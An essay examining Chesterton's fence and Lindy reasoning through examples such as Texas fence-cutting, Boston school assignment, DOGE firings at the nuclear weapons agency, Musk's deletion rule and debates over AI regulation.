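Even a perfect forecast of how long something will survive would not show whether it is good. RealClearBooks' *The Trad Mystique* (2022) says that the Lindy effect implies a value judgement, "the older, the better", without dictating one. Slavery had lasted for millennia by 1700, and someone applying the Lindy effect then would have predicted that it would last a very long time. It lasted because slaveholders profited from it and used force to keep it, while the people it harmed had little power to end it.

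Other things last because keeping them is so little trouble that nobody bothers to remove them, like the salt in Levi's paint. Alexander mentions customs that last because they deter criticism, such as a belief that anyone who questions the rules is a witch. He also warns that cultural evolution favours whatever spreads, which need not be ethical. Many cultures may have come to eat meat because it is nourishing, but that does not show whether eating it wrongs the animals.

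The political theorist Xavier Marquez made a more careful case for old institutions. In *Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism IV.5* (2010), he argued that a long-lived institution has presumably produced tolerable results in many different circumstances, so it has a reasonable chance of coping with unforeseeable ones. He did not claim that it was the best institution available. A later version of the argument, quoted by a participant in the forum thread *an epistemic argument for conservativism*, includes the premise that what people living under an institution find intolerable is connected with what really is intolerable. Even then, survival is good evidence only if the people who find an institution intolerable can get rid of it. Long survival is therefore better evidence for a custom that people can freely abandon, such as a way of cooking, than for one that somebody enforces.

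*A Problem with Chesterton's Fence* (2017), an essay on the politics blog Grim's Hall, recalls how a new king of Hawaii suddenly abolished the old taboos, which had been enforced until then. Many people feared the consequences, but as the story goes, nothing happened. A cousin of the king did lead a short rebellion to restore the taboos, but the islanders do not seem to have lost any hidden benefit on which their lives depended.

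### What the builder paid

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, proposed in 2012 that people judge value by cost instead of age. He argued that someone who has forgotten, or never knew, why money was spent can use the amount as a rough measure of value, much as a shopper who can't taste an apple before buying it judges it by its colour. Economists usually advise people to ignore money they can't recover. Szabo thought this advice was right when an investment is known to be hopeless, but often wrong when the reasons for the investment are unknown.

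Szabo imagined inheriting remote land with a puzzling fence on it. The records show only that the fence was expensive to build. Maintaining it indefinitely would cost far less than building it did, and slightly more than hiring an investigator. He would maintain the fence without investigating.

An example shows when he would be right. Suppose the fence cost 10,000, its upkeep comes to 1,000 and an investigator charges 900. Investigating can save the heir only the upkeep, and only if the fence is useless, so it is worth 900 only if the fence is at least 90 percent likely to be useless. If the fence has more than a one in ten chance of still being worth what it cost, keeping it is also better than removing it without investigating. But it is doubtful that the 10,000 the relative spent measures what the fence is worth to the heir, since the relative may have needed it for goats that the heir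 does not keep.

A reader of Szabo's post drew the opposite conclusion, suggesting that if the motive for an idea has been forgotten, the idea was probably a bad one or the circumstances behind it have passed.

### Two rules that people combine

Chesterton's rule asks for a reason whatever a thing's age. Lindy reasoning, when people use it to decide what to keep, counts age and asks for no reason. They give different advice in two of these four cases:

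| Case | Chesterton's fence | Lindy reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Old, purpose unknown: a village has left one field unploughed for 400 years and nobody knows why | Find out why before ploughing it | Its age counts strongly for leaving it |
| Old, purpose known: a toll gate from 1750 still collects money for a bridge that was paid off long ago | The reformer may remove it | Its age still counts for keeping it |
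| New, purpose unknown: an unexplained lock appeared on a cupboard last week | Find out why before removing it | Its age counts for very little |
| New, purpose known: since last month, staff have signed in so that the firm can count them | Judge it on its merits | Its age counts for very little |

Writers who combine the two rules are usually thinking of the unploughed field. The software engineer Matt Rickard, in his post *Chesterton's Fence*, calls the principle "closely related to the Lindy Effect". He thinks that the longer something has been around, the more likely it is to have an important reason behind it, and the more likely people are to have forgotten that reason. Alexander goes further and treats Chesterton as an early writer on cultural evolution who had "only the fuzziest idea" of his own subject. The fence passage doesn't support this reading, because it depends on someone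 having built the fence for a purpose, which cultural evolution doesn't require.

In *Chesterton's Fence, Bayes' theorem, and the decay of tradition*, Shaun Gallagher, another software engineer, connects the fence with Chesterton's idea of giving the dead a vote. He treats both as advice about how quickly old evidence should lose its weight. A weather forecaster rightly trusts last week's readings over last year's, but Pythagoras's theorem has not become less reliable with age. Gallagher allows that a programmer who has investigated a lot of puzzling code and nearly always found it useless could reasonably reject Chesterton's advice.

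In a 2013 discussion on LessWrong, one person claimed that Chesterton's fence protects older customs more than newer ones. Another expected the reverse. He granted that there is some evolutionary argument for a custom that nobody has bothered to change for centuries, but said that this argument was an appeal to the wisdom of ancestors and was different from Chesterton's fence.

Another commenter argued that when people have forgotten a custom's purpose, that is evidence against the custom. While a custom still serves its purpose, parents have good reason to explain it, because children are then more willing to learn the custom. Once the purpose has lapsed, explaining it only gives children an excuse to stop. So customs that reach us without an explanation are more likely to be obsolete. The reply was that people pass on the explanations that spread best, whether or not they are true, so a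 useful custom can easily survive with a false explanation or none. If Henrich is right about the caribou, the Naskapi's bone maps were a custom of that kind.

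## The parable in arguments over regulation, technology and AI

People who defend government rules with the parable often argue that a successful rule comes to look unnecessary. *Mowing down Chesterton's fences* (Puri, 2025), a column in Stanford University's student newspaper, gives vaccination as an example. Most living Americans do not remember when polio put thousands of children in wheelchairs every year, so they notice the drawbacks of vaccines more readily than the benefits.

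How the parable applies depends on which arrangement a writer calls the fence. Puri calls free trade a fence and accuses the Trump administration of tearing it down with tariffs. But he also says that high tariffs were the norm throughout history, so the people who built the free-trade system were themselves tearing down an older fence.

### Asking who wanted the rule

Kevin Corcoran, a consultant in healthcare economics, attacked this use of the parable in "Misusing Chesterton's Fence", a December 2022 post on the economics website Econlib. He thinks Chesterton's rule is good, but that critics of economic regulation have already followed it. They draw on public choice theory, which uses economics to study politics and treats lawmakers, officials and lobbyists as pursuing their own interests. They conclude that most regulation exists because lobbyists wanted special protection at the public's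 expense.

Corcoran is right that Chesterton's rule restrains only people who see no use in a thing. But a general theory of regulation does not give the history of a particular regulation. If most regulations serve lobbyists, any given one probably does too, but it may be an exception. A Marxist who assumes that powerful men put up every fence for their own benefit has the same problem. Corcoran himself told a reader that public choice is not a "theory of everything", so somebody has to check which laws it explains.

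Even if most regulations serve lobbyists, repealing all of them can do more harm than good. Suppose that 80 out of 100 regulations serve lobbyists and cost the public $1 million a year each, while the other 20 save the public $10 million a year each. Repealing all 100 would save $80 million a year and lose $200 million. The public would be $120 million a year worse off, contrary to the view of one of Corcoran's readers that a government could blindly undo a century of regulation and still come out ahead.

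Studies of regulation support Corcoran's case better than the theory does. The economist Ronald Coase, who edited *The Journal of Law and Economics*, recalled that almost all the studies of regulation it published had found bad results, such as higher prices and products that suited consumers less well. Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution concluded that environmental protections had probably done more good than harm, but that economic regulation in every other area had done more harm than good.

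These studies measured what regulations did, not why lawmakers passed them. Knowing what a regulation does now is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to repeal it. A critic with a good study of the regulation hardly needs the theory about lobbyists. Winston's exception also shows the danger of relying on the theory alone, since a reformer who assumed that clean-air rules were only a favour to some industry might repeal rules that were doing good.

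Another reader pointed out that lobbyists can also be behind a repeal. Corcoran agreed that much of what politicians call deregulation replaces old rules with new ones that favour special interests. Still, a selfish motive doesn't make a repeal harmful. In the early 1800s New York State gave Robert Livingston a monopoly on steamship service in its waters. Thomas Gibbons and Cornelius Vanderbilt broke it by running cheap ferries for their own profit, and the Supreme Court case that followed, *Gibbons v. Ogden*, opened up commerce between the states. A rule that lobbyists obtained for selfish reasons could also protect the public by accident.

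### Fences that served their builders

In Texas in the early 1880s, people fought over actual fences. Landowning ranchers put up miles of barbed wire, sometimes enclosing public land or blocking public roads. Cowboys who had grazed and watered cattle on the open range for decades cut the wire and burned the pastures of ranchers who rebuilt their fences. People died in the fighting, and the damage ran to tens of millions of dollars.

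The ranchers clearly put up the fences to keep the grass and water on their land for their own herds during a drought. Chesterton had inferred only that a fence seemed a good thing "for somebody", and in this case it was good for the rancher who built it. A fence-cutter who knew this had met Chesterton's condition, but he still needed an argument about who was entitled to the water. The ranchers had also removed something, because closing the range ended an arrangement that other people's livelihoods depended on.

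In 1884 the Texas legislature made fence-cutting a felony. It also banned people from fencing land that was not theirs and required gates in fences that crossed public roads. Ranchers could go on protecting their pasture, and travellers could use the roads again. The settlement favoured the ranchers, because the cowboys did not regain access to water on private land, but it dealt with two of the complaints without removing every fence.

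### Changing only the part that fails

The economist Tayfun Sönmez has developed a general method for this sort of repair. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) advises reformers to establish what the people involved want an institution to achieve, check whether it does, find the cause of any failure, and change only that. Sönmez adds that knowing an institution's history is often crucial to recognising its aims.

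One of his reforms concerned Boston's public schools. Families ranked the schools they wanted, and each school gave priority to some children, such as those with a sibling already there. The city considered everyone's first choices and filled those seats permanently before it considered any second choices.

Suppose Ann's family prefers North School but her brother attends South School. They put North first, and Ann does not get in. By then South has given its last seat to Ben, who put it first, even though Ann had priority over him. Her family would have done better to pretend that South was their favourite.

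In 2003 Sönmez and Atila Abdulkadiroğlu published a criticism of this procedure, and in 2005 Boston replaced it. The city kept the ranking forms and the priorities, but schools now assigned seats provisionally until the procedure finished. If North turned Ann down, South would compare her with Ben, give her the seat because of her brother, and send Ben on to his next choice. Families could no longer gain by hiding their real preferences.

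Even this careful reform had a result people did not expect. Boston meant to give children who lived near a school priority for half its seats, but from 2005 to 2013 the order in which the procedure filled seats almost cancelled that advantage. Neighbourhood children with the best lottery numbers took the reserved seats, though many of them would have won an unreserved seat anyway. The remaining neighbourhood children, who had worse numbers, then had to compete with everybody else.

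Sönmez's method also takes an institution's aims as given. It suits a reformer who wants schools to assign children fairly and thinks they are doing it badly, but it doesn't help someone who objects to the aim itself, such as a person who thinks a toll is a swindle.

### The nuclear weapons staff

On 20 February 2025 Elon Musk held up a chainsaw at a conservative conference. He was leading the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the Trump administration's programme for cutting federal spending and staff. A week earlier, the Energy Department had fired people who look after American nuclear weapons.

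The people fired worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which keeps the country's warheads safe and ready for use. Halper and Natanson, in *How DOGE detonated a crisis at a highly sensitive nuclear weapons agency*, reported that 314 were fired, or 17 percent of the agency's staff. Officials quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration fires and then tries to rehire nuclear weapons workers* (2025) said up to 350, while the Energy Department said fewer than 50.

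Department leaders drew up a list of everyone still on probation and fired most of them. Halper and Natanson write that the list included highly specialised experts who had recently been promoted or had joined from private companies. Supervisors had two hours to appeal and could write two or three sentences for each person they wanted to keep. At the Los Alamos laboratory, the department dismissed the radiation manager, the emergency preparedness manager and the fire protection engineer.

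The next morning, alarmed Republican members of Congress called the energy secretary, Chris Wright. By late that night, the agency's acting director had cancelled all but 28 of the dismissals. Supervisors had trouble reaching some of the reinstated staff because the department had locked those employees out of their email.

Wright later explained the mistake to a Senate committee, in testimony published by the Office of Senator Mark Kelly. He had taken "provisional employees" to mean new people in training, but the term could include someone who had worked at the department for 15 years and had just changed jobs. "That was a screw up," he said. He also said that all but two of the people he called back had returned, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 28.

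Several writers compared the people making these cuts to Chesterton's reformer. Ian Millhiser, in the Vox column *The case for conservatism* (2025), used the parable to criticize the administration's rapid cuts in general, and mentioned the nuclear agency as one they had left in serious trouble. Puri complained that Musk's team had not checked whether the people it dismissed oversaw nuclear warheads.

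The comparison is mostly fair. The people making the cuts did not know what the jobs were for, and they could have found out within days by phoning the supervisors, who did know. But the case is not evidence that old institutions serve purposes that people have forgotten, because nobody at the agency had forgotten what a fire protection engineer does, and Wright's own mistake concerned a word on a personnel list.

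The quick recall limited the damage but did not undo it. USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* reports that the firings "crushed morale" at an agency that had recently estimated it needed about 700 more people. Many of the jobs take years to learn, according to an agency plan quoted in Flatoff's *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (2025).

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Halper and Natanson that the agency was failing, and its plans for new warheads were late and over budget. Even critics who favoured an overhaul saw the firings as a missed opportunity, because the department had chosen whom to fire by how easy they were to dismiss.

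### Deleting parts and putting them back

Musk has a rule that seems to contradict Chesterton's. In a 2021 interview about his rocket company, SpaceX, he described five design steps, which GitLab's *Iteration at SpaceX* quotes. Engineers should question every requirement, then try to delete parts, and only afterwards simplify, speed up and automate what remains. "If you're not occasionally adding things back in, you are not deleting enough," he said. In the version in UMBC's *Musk's Engineering Philosophy*, engineers should add parts back at least 10 percent of the time.

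Musk's first step is closer to Chesterton than the slogan suggests. He insists that each requirement come with the name of a person who takes responsibility for it, since nobody can question a department. An engineer who follows the step will find out who put up the fence. But Chesterton thought the builder probably had a reason that the reformer had missed, while Musk tells engineers that their requirements are "definitely dumb".

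Suppose an engineer deletes 100 parts and has to restore 10. If each of the other 90 deletions saves $1,000, the deletions save money overall as long as each mistake costs less than $9,000. That is plausible on a test stand, where the people who changed the engine see it fail and still have the missing part. It is much less plausible once the rocket has a crew. Musk's rule makes trial removal routine, and it needs the same conditions to work.

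Musk applied the idea to government as well. *Move fast, break things, rebuild*, by Natanson, Dwoskin and colleagues, quotes a person familiar with his philosophy as saying "You should just cut" and that if something breaks, "you can just add things back in". If the department fired 314 people at the nuclear agency and 28 stayed fired, it reversed about ten dismissals for each one that stood, a far higher rate than one mistake in ten.

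Also unlike engine parts, dismissed staff may not come back. The Agriculture Department tried to recall staff who had been working on bird flu, but Brookings' *What happens to DOGE when Elon Musk is gone* reports that some had left no contact details. The National Endowment for the Humanities laid off Molly Hardy, its 2024 employee of the year, and invited her to an interview in March 2026, but she did not take the job, according to NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* (2026). A court ruled the mass firings of probationary staff illegal but did not order reinstatement for many of them, according to Zhang's *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026).

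It can also be hard to notice what has broken. The Social Security Administration lost 1,727 customer service representatives between the start of 2025 and May 2026. NOTUS reports that, to keep the phones answered, the agency asked employees in its risk and quality department to volunteer for 120-day stints taking calls. Callers are unlikely to notice missing quality checks as quickly as unanswered phones, because errors take time to build up.

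Federal agencies advertised over 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, compared with about 68,900 in the last five months of 2025, but most have replaced only a small share of the people they lost. Musk's supporters could say that the rule is working as intended, with agencies restoring what they turned out to need. But the number of vacancies can't show whether the posts still empty were unnecessary or whether losing them has done damage that has not yet come to light. Both may be true of different posts.

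### Adding fences and putting them back

In *Watch out for Chesterton's fences*, *Spectator* columnist Rory Sutherland accuses both intellectuals and "Silicon Valley types" of being too ready to reinvent things for the sake of conceptual neatness. His examples are political. He says electoral reformers overlook a hidden virtue of disproportional voting systems, which is that they let voters throw a bad government out completely.

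This is a good reason to look at what an untidy arrangement does before replacing it. But Sutherland goes too far when he treats confidence that a fence is redundant as a sign of ignorance. Primo Levi had added the salt to the anti-rust paint himself, which is why he was confident it was useless. A campaigner for proportional representation may know Sutherland's argument and still think fair representation matters more.

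Stéphan Tulkens, who maintains free software that anyone can propose changes to, calls breaking a working system by ignoring Chesterton's fence a "rite of passage" for programmers. But in *From Chesterton's fence to Chesterton's gap*, Tulkens (2026) complains mainly about a newer problem, which is strangers who see no fence and build one without asking why there isn't one already. Writing code now takes almost no effort, so they send him 10,000 lines at a time. The additions are often well made, but nobody asked for them, and somebody has to maintain them afterwards.

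Tulkens argues that he can produce code as easily as anyone else, so if his project lacks a feature, he probably had a reason to leave it out. This inference is stronger than it would have been a few years ago, when a feature took a month to write and its absence might only have meant that he had no time. Unlike the builder of an old fence, he can also answer questions, and a short message takes less effort than reviewing 10,000 lines of code.

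Jason Crawford's 2025 essay told people to learn why a fence came down before restoring it. He also suggests that they may then find something better than the original, such as a hedgerow, a chalk line or a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Someone who misses close-knit villages, for instance, might look for a way to have helpful neighbours who don't police everyone's private life.

A fence is not always taken down for a reason, though Crawford assumes it was. One reader pointed out that leaving a community is easier than joining one. Someone who wants less community can rent a flat across town, but someone who wants more may spend years as a newcomer. Community could therefore decline below the level most people want without anyone deciding that it should. Chesterton described the family household declining in much the same way, through individual departures.

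### Rules for AI, and rules that do not exist yet

In arguments about AI, the fence can be a law much older than the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, argues that the common law, the general rules that judges have built up case by case, is the best tool for governing new technologies. Dickinson warns that special statutes entrench established companies, suppress experiments and displace older legal principles.

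Chesterton's argument supports only part of this. It is an argument against a legislature exempting AI companies from negligence claims without knowing what those claims achieve, but not against leaving negligence law alone and adding a duty to report accidents. The prediction that such a duty would entrench large companies needs separate evidence.

The fence can also be a rule about AI itself. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the EU's AI Act before the Act had fully come into force. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes the objections of groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now, which had worked to get the law passed and feared losing protections they had won. The people who had written and campaigned for the Act could still explain its purpose, but some of its duties had not yet begun, so nobody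 could observe what they did in practice. The two sides had to argue over predicted benefits and drawbacks, as they would over a new law.

A smaller case at the Agriculture Department is closer to the parable. Staff there had raised concerns about AI, and the department had banned ChatGPT from its computers. Natanson and colleagues report that, under DOGE, a senior official announced that an AI bot would search the department's databases for spending on diversity programmes. Across the government, many workers who knew the existing AI tools and policies had lost their jobs in the purge of probationary staff. Removing such people along with the rules makes it harder to find out later what the rules were for.

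The parable is little help with AI rules that nobody has made yet, because it starts from a fence that somebody built. If a country has no law on AI systems that can act on their own, the usual reason is that such systems did not exist when legislators wrote its older laws, so the gap is not evidence that they thought a law unwise. Supporters of a new law cannot rely on the parable either, since wanting to prevent a future harm is different from respecting a past decision. Crawford's version would apply if a legislature had debated a law and rejected it, because people could then look up its reasons.

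Readers of Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post on the "meta-fence" disagreed over whether past success in removing fences is relevant to AI. One reader accepted that removing a fence almost never makes society collapse, at least when the fence is in real danger of removal. He thought the same probably applied to warnings that the world will end if people program an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can) without taking great care over its goals. Armstrong replied that people have "rather more experience" of taking down fences than of programming an AGI's goals.

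The reader is right that people have often predicted disaster wrongly and that an alarming prediction is weak evidence by itself. But the changes in Armstrong's record, such as the gradual extension of the vote, left time to see how each step turned out and to correct mistakes. Someone who builds a powerful AI with careless goals might not be able to correct the first mistake, so the record is poor evidence about that risk.
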